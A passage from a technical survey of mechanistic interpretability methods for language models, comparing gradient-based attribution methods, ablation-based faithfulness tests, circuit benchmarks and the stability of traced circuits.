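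GIM's defenders can reply that Edin and colleagues designed it to estimate joint effects and tested it on whole subgraphs. If two tokens can stand in for each other, a high score for either one is wrong as an estimate of its individual effect, but the subgraph may still need both. Zhang and Wang accept this and say their result does not invalidate GIM for its intended use.

The result also depends on which heads are counted. In another test on Pythia-410M, with 20 prompts, the error for attention heads was 4.4% with attribution patching, 2.9% with AtP\*, 2.6% with GIM and 1.0% with the one-step correction. GIM can therefore improve the estimate for a typical head while still distorting the estimates for the few heads with the largest effects.

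Zhang and Wang also tested their correction on whole subgraphs, using the two measures from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Edin and colleagues had used to evaluate GIM. The five-step version beat EAP and EAP-IG on both measures in five of six settings. In the sixth, Gemma-2-2B on IOI, EAP-IG's subgraphs recovered much more of the model's performance than the corrected method's did, and EAP's matched the model's behaviour more closely. These tests did not include GIM, so they don't show whether GIM or the correction finds better subgraphs.

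### Replacing the local derivatives

A different approach keeps the single backward pass but changes what it multiplies. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, use rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the components that produced it. Their score has the same form as attribution patching:

$$\hat{c}(n) = \big(n(x_{\text{corrupted}}) - n(x_{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top} \rho_n$$

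The coefficient $\rho_n$ takes the place of the gradient. Linear layers use their ordinary derivatives, and three other kinds of step have their own rules:

- **Normalisation.** The rule treats the divisor as a constant.
- **Activation functions.** GELU multiplies its input $x$ by a factor $\Phi(x)$ between 0 and 1. The rule holds this factor fixed, so the coefficient is $\Phi(x)$ instead of the slope of GELU.
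- **Gates.** Where an MLP layer multiplies two signals, the rule halves the coefficient, as GIM does.

The normalisation rule helps when a patch replaces a whole vector with another of similar length. Suppose the step divides a vector by its length, and patching changes the vector from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The length stays at 1, so the result changes by (−1, 1), which the rule predicts exactly because it holds the divisor fixed. The ordinary gradient predicts (0, 1) because, to first order, movement along the original vector changes only its length, and the division cancels that change.

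The activation rule replaces the slope at the current input with the slope of a straight line from zero to the current output. Around an input of −0.75, GELU is almost flat:

| Change in the neuron's input | True change in output | Gradient | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 to 0 | 0.170 | 0.001 | 0.170 |
| −0.75 to 2 | 2.124 | 0.002 | 0.623 |
| −0.75 to −0.70 | 0.0006 | 0.00004 | 0.011 |

The rule is exact when patching sets the input to zero. Its estimate is closer than the gradient's for the larger change, but much too high for the small one. It also avoids the near-zero slopes that make the gradient miss an effect altogether.

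Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the scores with activation patching on 100 IOI prompts in eight models. They patched the residual stream and the outputs of whole attention and MLP layers. The table gives the correlations for five of the models, with attribution patching first and RelP second:

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
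| GPT-2 Large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.95 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

RelP correlated better with activation patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models. The exception was the attention outputs of GPT-2 small, where attribution patching was already accurate. The gains for attention were smaller in most models, as we might expect, since Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for attention and left the softmax gradient unchanged. Any component that acts through a saturated softmax would still have a score close to zero.

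RelP's largest gains are for MLP outputs. Part of the reason may be the first MLP layer, which attribution patching estimates badly in GPT-2 small. A few very wrong scores can bring a correlation close to zero even if the others are accurate. Correlation also ignores scale, so scores that were all twice the true effect would still have a correlation of 1. The results show that RelP finds roughly the right pattern of effects for whole layers. They don't show that the sizes are right or that single heads would benefit as much. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, RelP's correlations are only 0.55 to 0.62.

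RelP also worked for graphs of learned features. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used it to choose features for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M and compared the resulting subgraphs with those from ten-step integrated gradients. The two kinds of subgraph preserved the model's behaviour about equally well, and about 100 features accounted for most of it. RelP did somewhat better for subgraphs of neurons. It needs one backward pass instead of ten, but researchers have to choose suitable rules for each architecture.

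## Testing a traced subgraph by intervention

Even an exact score describes only one component or edge, with the rest of the network running normally. Calling a traced subgraph a circuit is a claim about all its parts together, so researchers also test the subgraph as a whole. They ablate part of the network, let everything downstream recompute, and measure the metric.

### Sufficiency, necessity and random subgraphs

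To test whether a subgraph is sufficient, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the behaviour survives. To test whether it is necessary, they ablate the subgraph itself and check whether the behaviour disappears. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) puts both results on the same scale:

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness}(C) = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

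Here $m(M)$ is the average metric of the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the average with everything ablated. $m(C)$ is the average with only the subgraph $C$ intact, and $m(\overline{C})$ is the average with only $C$ ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the full model and 0.5 with everything ablated. If the subgraph alone gives 2.9, its faithfulness is 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8. If ablating the subgraph leaves 1.1, its completeness is 0.6 / 3.0 = 0.2.

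Subtracting $m(\varnothing)$ can change the result considerably. On subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small's metric was −0.16 on corrupted prompts and 0.16 on clean ones. A subgraph that scores 0 is halfway between the two, so its faithfulness is 0.5. Without the subtraction, dividing its score by the full model's would give 0.

Other researchers use "completeness" for a stricter test. According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), Wang and colleagues ablated randomly chosen parts of their circuit and compared the circuit's behaviour with the full model's under the same ablations. If the circuit includes everything the model uses, the two behaviours should stay similar. The review also describes a test for minimality, in which researchers remove parts of the circuit and check that the behaviour changes.

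A subgraph should also outperform others of the same size. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of 75 circuits ranked at the 100th percentile against 100 random sets with the same number of edges. This test is easy to pass. If a task needs ten particular edges and a random set contains 1% of the network's edges, the set has about a 1 in $10^{20}$ chance of containing all ten. Beating random sets shows that the scores carry some information about the task. Outperforming a subgraph of the same size chosen by a different scoring method is much harder.

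### What replaces the ablated activations

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show that faithfulness depends on the ablation as well as on the subgraph. On indirect object identification (IOI), for example, the subgraph has a different job with each kind of replacement value:

| Replacement value | Information it removes | What the subgraph has to do |
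|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component computed | Work out that a name comes next, and choose the right one |
| Mean over similar prompts | Whatever varies between those prompts | Choose the right name |
| Value from a corrupted prompt | Whatever differs between the two prompts | Choose the right name while the ablated parts carry information about other names |

Miller and colleagues show that the choice of ablation can change which edges belong to a circuit. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a program rather than trained. At each position, it outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are an "x". One edge carries token positions from the input to an attention head. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's value with its value from a corrupted prompt changes nothing, and this test leaves the edge out of the circuit. Setting the value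 to zero removes the position information the head uses, so zero ablation keeps the edge in. Earlier work had taken the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer and tested three discovery methods based on corrupted inputs, none of which fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues used the corrupted-input circuit instead, all three recovered it perfectly.

The choice of ablation also affects results for circuits in trained models. Wang and colleagues replaced the attention heads outside their IOI circuit with mean values, and the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. But their hypothesis is about particular edges at particular token positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated the edges outside the circuit at those positions, the median recovery was well over 100%. Recovery was lower when they ablated every position, and also when they used corrupted prompts instead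 of means.

The percentage of the logit difference that a subgraph recovers also depends on whether it is calculated before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the subgraph's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so averaging first gives 100% recovery. Calculating recovery for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. For the IOI circuit, recovery on some prompts reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, so Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases too.

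Researchers can also run the network on the corrupted prompt and restore the subgraph's clean activations. This is a weaker test of sufficiency than running the network on the clean prompt with corrupted values on every edge outside the subgraph, which lets clean information reach the output only through the subgraph. When activations are restored instead, clean information can also leave the restored components along edges outside the subgraph.

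### Path patterns and gradient size in BERT

Lu and colleagues made the most direct comparison between tracing paths and ranking by gradient size, as a test of their influence patterns. For each sentence, they collected the patterns of all the words that favoured the correct answer. They kept the token vectors on these patterns, set every other token vector to zero at each layer, and measured how often this reduced BERT still preferred the correct answer. They then kept the same number of vectors chosen in four other ways:

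- by internal influence, the gradient averaged between a sentence of blank mask embeddings and the real sentence
- by conductance, which also takes account of how strongly a vector responds to the input
- by attention, following the route with the largest product of attention weights
- at random, averaged over 50 draws

The table gives the accuracy of the full and the reduced models. Guessing would give about 0.50.

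| Task | Full BERT | Path patterns | Conductance | Largest gradient | Attention | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, object relative clause | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Agreement, subject relative clause | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Agreement, sentence complement | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Agreement, prepositional phrase | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
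| Reflexive pronouns, number | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Reflexive pronouns, gender | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

Gradient size alone averaged 0.59 over the seven tasks, hardly better than the 0.55 for random vectors. Random vectors did better on three of the tasks.

However, conductance achieves most of the improvement over gradient size without tracing paths. It scores each layer separately and averages 0.89, about three quarters of the way from 0.59 for gradient size to 0.98 for the patterns. Lu and colleagues explain in their appendix why conductance and the patterns do similarly well. The influence of a pattern with only one internal node equals that node's conductance, so choosing the best node in each layer will often give nearly the same route. Internal influence, by contrast, can select a vector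 to which the output is very sensitive but which contains no information about the subject of the sentence.

On reflexive pronouns, the model cut down to the path patterns did better than the full BERT. The task is to complete sentences like "the author that the guard likes hurt" with "himself" or "themselves". The reduced model chose the pronoun with the right grammatical number 98% of the time, compared with 83% for BERT. The two models must therefore disagree on at least 15% of these sentences, and on at least 26% of those in the gender task.

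Lu and colleagues' metric was the score of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one, and they kept patterns only for words that raised this metric. The reduced model therefore had no patterns for words that mislead BERT. Its high accuracy shows that the kept vectors contain enough information to answer correctly, but it does not reproduce BERT's errors, which are also part of BERT's behaviour. To test whether the reduced model behaves like BERT, they could have chosen patterns for BERT's actual prediction and measured agreement with BERT instead of with the answer key. The random and attention baselines also had no access to the correct answer, which partly explains their low scores.

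The kept units are also large. Each is the complete vector for a token at one layer, so the test shows which positions are enough but not which heads. When Lu and colleagues kept only the single attention head or skip connection on each step of a pattern, accuracy on the four agreement tasks fell to between 0.56 and 0.70. In BERT they also tested only sufficiency. They did not remove the patterns and keep the rest, although they had done this with the main path in the LSTM.

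### Nudging an activation and blocking a gradient

Instead of ablating a component, a researcher could use its gradient to intervene. One way is to move the activation $h$ a small distance $\epsilon$ along its gradient $g$ and check that the metric rises. To first order, the result is certain in advance:

$$M(h + \epsilon g) - M(h) \approx \epsilon\, g^{\top} g = \epsilon \|g\|^2$$

If a component's gradient is (3, 4), adding $\epsilon = 0.01$ times that gradient to its activation raises the metric by about 0.25. The metric will rise for every component with a nonzero gradient if the nudge is small enough, including one whose activation is the same on the clean and corrupted prompts and so contributes nothing to the difference between them. Choosing components by their gradients and then confirming them with small nudges is circular, because both steps measure sensitivity. A saturated component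 would fail both, even if the prediction depended on it.

Changing an activation by a large amount gives new information, because the gradient only gives the slope at the current activation. If the output changes as intended, this shows that the component can control it. But the network may never move the activation in that direction on its own. Activation patching avoids this objection by setting the activation to its value on the corrupted prompt.

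Blocking the gradient at an edge means setting the gradient that passes back along it to zero. GradDrop does this for whole layers. The forward computation is unchanged, so the prediction is the same. The earlier function $f(x,y) = e^x + (x-y)y$ shows the difference from ablation. At $x = 1$ and $y = 0.5$, the gradient with respect to $y$ is zero, because its two paths cancel:

| Change to the edge from $y$ into the subtraction | Output | Gradient with respect to $y$ |
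|---|---|---|
| None | 2.97 | 0 |
| Block the gradient | 2.97 | 0.5 |
| Set the value on the edge to 0 | 3.22 | 1 |

Blocking the gradient shows that the paths through this edge contributed −0.5 to the total. That is useful for finding cancellation, but it is a statement about the gradient. Only changing the value shows what the function does without the edge. (In training, blocking a gradient does have a lasting effect, because it changes how the optimiser updates the weights.)

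### Learning an intervention

Gradient descent can also search for an intervention that produces a chosen result, such as another prompt's answer. Distributed alignment search does this by learning a unit vector $d$ in a component's activation space. If $h_b$ is the activation on one prompt and $\Delta$ is the activation on another prompt minus $h_b$, the method replaces $h_b$ with $h_b + d\,d^{\top}\Delta$, which adds only the part of the difference that lies along $d$.

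Tanyel and Ayvaz use a two-dimensional example to show how patching along a single direction can create an effect that the network doesn't normally produce. Suppose switching prompts changes an activation by (1, 0), but later layers use only the second number. Patching the whole activation then doesn't change the output. Patching only along the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ adds (0.5, 0.5), which changes the output by 0.5 and gives the activation a second number that neither prompt produces. The rest of the difference, (0.5, −0.5), would cancel the effect, but the method leaves it out.

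They looked for this effect in six models of up to about a billion parameters. They patched 18,221 combinations of a layer and a region of the sentence, and compared the learned direction with the whole activation at the same place. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, patching the learned direction changed the output, but patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, alone or together with another region. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of switching the entire prompt.

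One of the larger discrepancies was in Qwen2.5-0.5B, on a review containing the word "cherished". Patching the whole layer-10 activation at that word had about 10% of the effect of switching the prompt, while patching the learned direction had 86%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their original values, the learned direction's effect fell to 9%, so most of it had come from making later heads attend more to the word. Holding the attention weights fixed in the forward pass is a real intervention, unlike blocking the gradient through them.

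Most of the excess came from the training objective, as it did at the network's last activation. Testing on separate prompts does not remove it. On new IOI templates with two names, a direction learned at the last activation still had a larger effect than switching the whole prompt in all 13 models tested. Generalising to new prompts therefore shows only that the direction can control the network.

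A learned intervention can show that a component's activation space contains a direction that controls the answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing the intervention's effect with that of patching the whole activation at the same place before claiming that the network uses the direction. If patching the whole activation has no effect, they advise against counting the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that place. They acknowledge that the comparison covers only the size of the effect, not whether the direction represents the concept. Edge Pruning also learns by gradient descent, but it has less freedom because its final masks can only select between current and corrupted values.

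### Updating only the selected weights

Researchers can also change the weights of a traced subgraph. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) does this to edit facts in language models. Editing methods often succeed on the fact itself but fail on questions that depend on it. For example, if an edit changes a football coach's citizenship, the model should also name a different head of state for the coach's country.

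MCircKE scores edges with EAP-IG on a question that combines several facts, keeps the top few thousand, and fine-tunes only their weight matrices. After an edit with MCircKE, GPT-2 Large answered 50.4% of such questions correctly, compared with 35.0% for the best earlier method, which trains on extra multi-step questions. Scores on two benchmarks of unrelated knowledge changed by only 0.10% and 0.24%.

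To test whether the choice of edges mattered, Zhao and colleagues tried other choices on 1,000 edits:

| Weights updated | Questions about the edited fact | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| MCircKE's edges | 73.17% | 67.73% |
| The full model | 61.40% | 39.30% |
| All MLP layers only | 58.85% | 26.00% |
| Equal number of random edges | 26.35% | 15.13% |

The edges EAP-IG selected were clearly a good place to make these edits. But fine-tuning creates new behaviour, so the edits' success does not show that the same weights produced the old answer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that freezing the rest of the model also acts as regularisation, which keeps irrelevant updates from interfering. That could explain part of the gain over updating the whole model, and updating a different restricted set of weights might bring some of the same benefit.

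The comparison with random edges should answer this question, but its result is hard to interpret. GPT-2 Large has 720 attention heads and 36 MLP layers, and MCircKE usually uses 4,000 edges for this model. That many random edges would touch nearly all of the heads and MLP layers, so we would expect updating them to work about as well as updating the full model. Instead, accuracy on multi-step questions was less than half as high. A clearer test would update an equal number of weights in the same layers but outside the selected subgraph.

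There is also evidence that the best places to edit can differ from the places where a computation happens. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) cites earlier work in which the components that causal tests identified were not the best ones to update.

### Backup components

Ablation changes the forward computation, so it avoids the circularity of gradient-based tests, but its results can still be misleading. Suppose component A contributes 3 to the logit difference, and component B contributes nothing while A is active but 2 if A is ablated. Ablating A lowers the total by only 1, and ablating B changes nothing. Mueller relates this to what philosophers call preemption, where one cause acts first and prevents another from having an effect. The backup heads in GPT-2 small behave this way.

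A traced subgraph that contains A but not B would pass the sufficiency test, because A alone gives the full 3. It would do badly on the necessity test, because 2 of the 3 remain after A is removed. The low score would not mean that the tracing was wrong, since A did all the work on the original prompt. The stricter completeness test reveals what is missing:

| | Full network | Subgraph with only A |
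|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 3 | 3 |
| A removed | 2 | 0 |

The subgraph and the network give the same output until we remove A from both. B plays no part in producing this prediction, so it belongs in the circuit only if the circuit must also predict what happens when A is damaged. Mueller notes that researchers can find backups by ablating known components and checking whether others begin to affect the output.

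### Several sufficient causes

Two components may also be active at once when either would be enough, which Mueller calls overdetermination. For example, if the output is 1 when A + B is at least 1 and 0 otherwise, and A and B are both 1, then removing either one doesn't change the output, but removing both lowers it to 0. The gradient is also zero, because a small change in either leaves the sum above 1.

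In this case, a subgraph with only A or only B has a faithfulness of 1 but completely fails the necessity test. So even when a subgraph has a perfect sufficiency score, the network may have other ways of producing the answer.

Mueller suggests searching over sets of components, and activating a component where it is normally inactive as well as removing it where it is active. If both start at 0, setting A to 1 raises the output to 1, which identifies A as a cause. Testing on varied prompts can also help, because two components that have the same effect on one kind of prompt may have different effects on another.

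How much this matters in practice is uncertain. Mueller says researchers had not yet found this kind of simultaneous redundancy in large language models, although redundancy in general is common there. More often, each of several causes contributes to the effect, so removing any one of them measurably changes it.

### Steps that don't change the output

Another problem arises when researchers keep only components that affect the final output. A component can change a later one that affects the output, yet have no overall effect on the output itself. Suppose the output is B minus C, and A adds 2 to both B and C. Ablating A then changes B and C but not the output, so researchers would exclude A even though it helps explain B's value.

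Mueller found such missing steps in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Its sparse feature circuit for continuing numbered lists included a fourth-layer feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no edges led into that feature. Mueller repeated the search using the feature's activation as the metric instead of the logit difference. The new graph showed features for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences. A subgraph can therefore pass a sufficiency test on the final answer and still leave out the steps that explain one of its components. Including every local step would make the graph too large to read, so Mueller recommends keeping only some.

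### Activations outside the normal range

An ablated network may also break down because it receives activations that never occur in normal use. Miller and colleagues list zeros and random noise as the replacements most likely to cause this. Means are usually closer to ordinary activations, but not always. Mueller gives the example of two neurons whose joint activations lie on a circle, so their mean is the centre, a combination that never occurs. Replacement values from a corrupted prompt are ones that each component actually produces, but the ablated network still combines activations from two prompts.

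This makes low scores harder to interpret than high ones. Lu and colleagues describe their ablation of BERT as seemingly highly invasive, since it sets most token vectors to zero. Random vectors may have scored only 0.55 partly because the zeros disrupted the later layers, and not only because the kept vectors lacked the relevant information. Such disruption is unlikely to explain the path patterns' score of 0.96 on object relative clauses, though it may have widened the gap between the methods.

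## Whether traced subgraphs match known and repeatable circuits

Different subgraphs can all have high faithfulness, so one good score doesn't show that a tracing method has found the mechanism the network uses. Researchers therefore also check whether tracing recovers the mechanism in networks they already understand, whether it returns much the same subgraph on similar prompts, and whether ablating that subgraph harms its own task more than unrelated tasks. If other subgraphs do equally well, researchers also need a reason to prefer the traced one or to treat them all as equivalent.

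### Networks with a known circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) describes 86 small transformers trained to contain circuits specified in advance. Compiling a program into a transformer's weights, as in Miller and colleagues' example, also gives a network with a known circuit. But most of the weights and activations in a compiled network are zero, so results may not carry over to ordinary trained networks. Gupta and colleagues trained 85 of their models using compiled networks as templates, and the last one using a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

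They matched each component in a template to a component in a new network, then trained the new network to meet three conditions:

- It gives the right answer on ordinary inputs.
- If a matched component receives its activation from another input, the output changes as it would in the template.
- If an unmatched component receives its activation from another input, the output stays the same.

The last condition prevents the network from using components outside the specified circuit to compute its output. Suppose the network should compute $3x + 2$. Without this condition, one unmatched component could add $x$ and another could subtract it. The output would be correct and the matched components would behave as specified, but patching either unmatched component would change the output.

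Even in these networks, which components count as part of the circuit depends partly on the ablation method. Gupta and colleagues found that replacing components outside the circuit with average values had no effect, but replacing some of them with zeros did.

Gupta and colleagues scored each tracing method by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On 16 of the models, ACDC, which patches edges one at a time, did significantly better than EAP and two methods that learn masks by gradient descent, but not significantly better than EAP-IG. Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC and EAP-IG are equally good on the benchmark, but a comparison on only 16 models could easily miss a moderate difference.

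EAP did poorly, perhaps because of saturation. The gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because training continued until every validation answer was right. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found that the problem affects only some of the networks. They ran each method 30 times on ten InterpBench networks and kept as many edges as the known circuit has. EAP's subgraphs gave the full network's answer 26% of the time on one network and 59% on another, but more than 95% on the other eight. With EAP-IG, the average was at least 99.7% on all ten.

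Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on the benchmark's small networks won't be faithful on large language models. This is doubtful for EAP, since the small gradients may come from the networks' unusual training. Success on the benchmark is also limited evidence that a method will work on language models, because each benchmark network has only one task, while the components of a language model serve many.

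### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested methods on both a known circuit and pretrained models. They trained one small network to contain a specified IOI circuit, and chose four pretrained models and four tasks: IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Each prompt has a fixed corrupted counterpart, so all methods are tested on the same pairs.

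For each task, a method supplies subgraphs of increasing size, from 0.1% of the network's edges to 50%. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the subgraph with a proportion $k$ of the edges, the benchmark's two measures are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

These are the measures on which Edin and colleagues compared GIM with EAP-IG. A high CPR means that the subgraphs favour the right answer, and a CMD of 0 means that they match the full model. The table gives the AUROC for the known circuit and the CMD for some of the pretrained models:

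| Method | Known IOI circuit (AUROC) | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Llama-3.1, easier science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Patching each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too slow |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
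| Information flow routes (no gradients) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs does best on average over the pretrained models. On the known circuit, however, it scores no higher than information flow routes. That method selects edges by how similar one component's output is to the next one's input, and it does badly on the pretrained models. EAP with mean ablation has the second-highest AUROC, but its subgraphs are much less faithful than those of ordinary EAP. So the method that finds the most faithful subgraphs isn't necessarily the best at finding a known circuit. But the AUROC comes from a single small network, so small differences in AUROC mean little.

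The score of 0.28 for patching each edge is surprising, because patching is the standard that the gradient methods approximate. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples, and that measuring edges one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many together. Using too few examples would move the score towards 0.5 rather than below it, so it can't be the whole explanation.

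CMD also gives little information about small circuits. It integrates over the proportion of edges included, so half of its range consists of subgraphs with more than half the edges. A method whose subgraphs recovered nothing at any size up to 2% of the edges, and everything from 5% upwards, would still have a CMD of about 0.035, close to the best scores in the table. In GPT-2 small, 2% is about 650 edges, more than many proposed circuits contain.

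*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports results on the same benchmark for eight newer circuit-finding methods, entered by three teams. One team got the highest CPR scores by averaging the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and Edge Pruning initialized with EAP-IG's scores. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this combination had a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs, but both had a CMD of 0.03. The combination was better at finding edges that help the right answer, but no better at reproducing the model's behaviour. None of the eight methods has a published score on the network with the known circuit, so their gains don't show that they recover mechanisms better.

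### Agreement with hand-found circuits

Before these benchmarks, researchers usually checked tracing methods against circuits that others had worked out by hand. Gupta and colleagues point out that such circuits are not completely faithful, so nobody can be sure they are the ones the network uses.

Syed and colleagues tested EAP on three circuits, including the Docstring circuit. Geng and colleagues ran published circuits while replacing the activations on every edge outside them with activations from other prompts. The IOI circuit gave the full model's answer 99% of the time, but the Docstring circuit did so only 34% of the time. Subgraphs of the same size from EAP-IG, ACDC and a mask-learning method averaged 34.5% to 37.2%. A method that recovered the published Docstring circuit perfectly would therefore have found a subgraph that usually gives a different answer from the model, at least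 with these replacement values.

Hand-found circuits also aren't independent of the methods they are used to test. Researchers found them largely by patching components, and gradient scores approximate patching. When a gradient method recovers one of these circuits, it mainly shows that a fast method can reproduce the results of a slow one. The IOI circuit is better evidence than most, because Wang and colleagues also studied what its heads attend to and copy. But a method can find the easily visible part of a circuit and miss the rest. For example, Spectral Circuit Analysis ranked the name mover heads highly but missed heads that detect the repeated name.

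### Repeating the search

A method that has found a real mechanism should find it again. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this for EAP and several variants, including EAP-IG, on IOI, subject-verb agreement and Greater-Than. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and repeated the search after each of these changes:

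- They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts at random, so that some prompts appeared more than once and others not at all. This is called bootstrapping.
- They generated new prompts of the same kind, or reworded the existing ones.
- They made corrupted inputs by adding random noise of different strengths to the token embeddings.
- They changed settings, such as the scoring method or whether to combine scores by their mean or median.

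They compared the resulting subgraphs with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two subgraphs share divided by the number that appear in either. If two subgraphs of 100 edges each share 50, their index is 50/150, or 0.33.

Méloux and colleagues report that the subgraphs were highly unstable under nearly all of these changes, and that no method was consistently more stable than the others. Gradients cause only part of this instability. When the researchers measured exact effects by patching every edge on every prompt, for IOI in GPT-2 small, those effects also varied greatly from prompt to prompt. Gradient estimates add further error, and a small change in score can move an edge across the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.1, an edge that scores 0.101 on one dataset and 0.099 on another appears in only one of the two subgraphs.

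Even when an edge's effect varies widely between prompts, averaging over more prompts should reduce the instability from resampling. If the effect has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 0.1, as large as the mean. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.01. More prompts can't remove the instability from rewording, new corrupted inputs or different settings, because these change the quantity the method estimates.

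In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) instead describe the circuits that EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-GP produce as highly stable across resampled data. The disagreement may come from the unit of comparison. Their toolkit records scores for whole components or neurons, while Méloux and colleagues compared sets of edges. Two searches can select the same heads but different connections between them.

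Researchers can also use bootstrapping to choose edges. In their shared-task entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), Nikankin and colleagues noted that EAP-IG can give the same edge a positive score on some prompts and a negative one on others. They recomputed the scores on many resampled datasets and discarded edges whose scores had inconsistent signs. From the remaining edges, they selected a fixed proportion by highest positive score and the rest by absolute score. They also replaced greedy selection with integer linear programming, which searches for the best set of edges under given constraints.

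The entry's CMD was 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in Qwen-2.5, compared with 0.03 and 0.02 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. On the colour questions in Llama-3.1, its CMD was much worse, at 0.45 compared with 0.14. Because the entry combined three changes, these results don't show how much the bootstrapping contributed. The filter may also remove real parts of the mechanism, since an edge can help on one kind of prompt and hurt on another.

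### Consistency and specificity

Resampling whole datasets can hide differences between prompts. Li and Subramani traced a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, using EAP-IG and RelP on five models and six tasks. They kept the top 10% of components or neurons for each prompt, and defined the task's circuit as the components or neurons kept for at least half of the prompts. They measured consistency as the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they set the task's own circuit to zero, then did the same with the other tasks' circuits, and compared the losses in accuracy.

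| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra loss from ablating the task's own circuit (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers were consistent across prompts but hardly specific to a task. Ablating the circuit for arithmetic or science questions harmed another task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit did. In neuron circuits, few neurons recurred across prompts, but ablating those that did mostly harmed their own task. Ablating the neuron circuit for IOI, however, left accuracy unchanged. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neuron circuits, so using finer units did not make circuits both consistent and specific.

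Much of the overlap between tasks comes from treating a whole MLP layer as one component. Gemma-2-2B has 234 components, 26 of which are MLP layers, so the top 10% is about 23 components. In the Gemma models, more than 93% of the components in EAP-IG's circuits were MLP layers. If two tasks' circuits each contain 22 of the 26 MLP layers, they share at least 18, however different the tasks are. The circuits would look similar even if the two tasks used different neurons in every layer.

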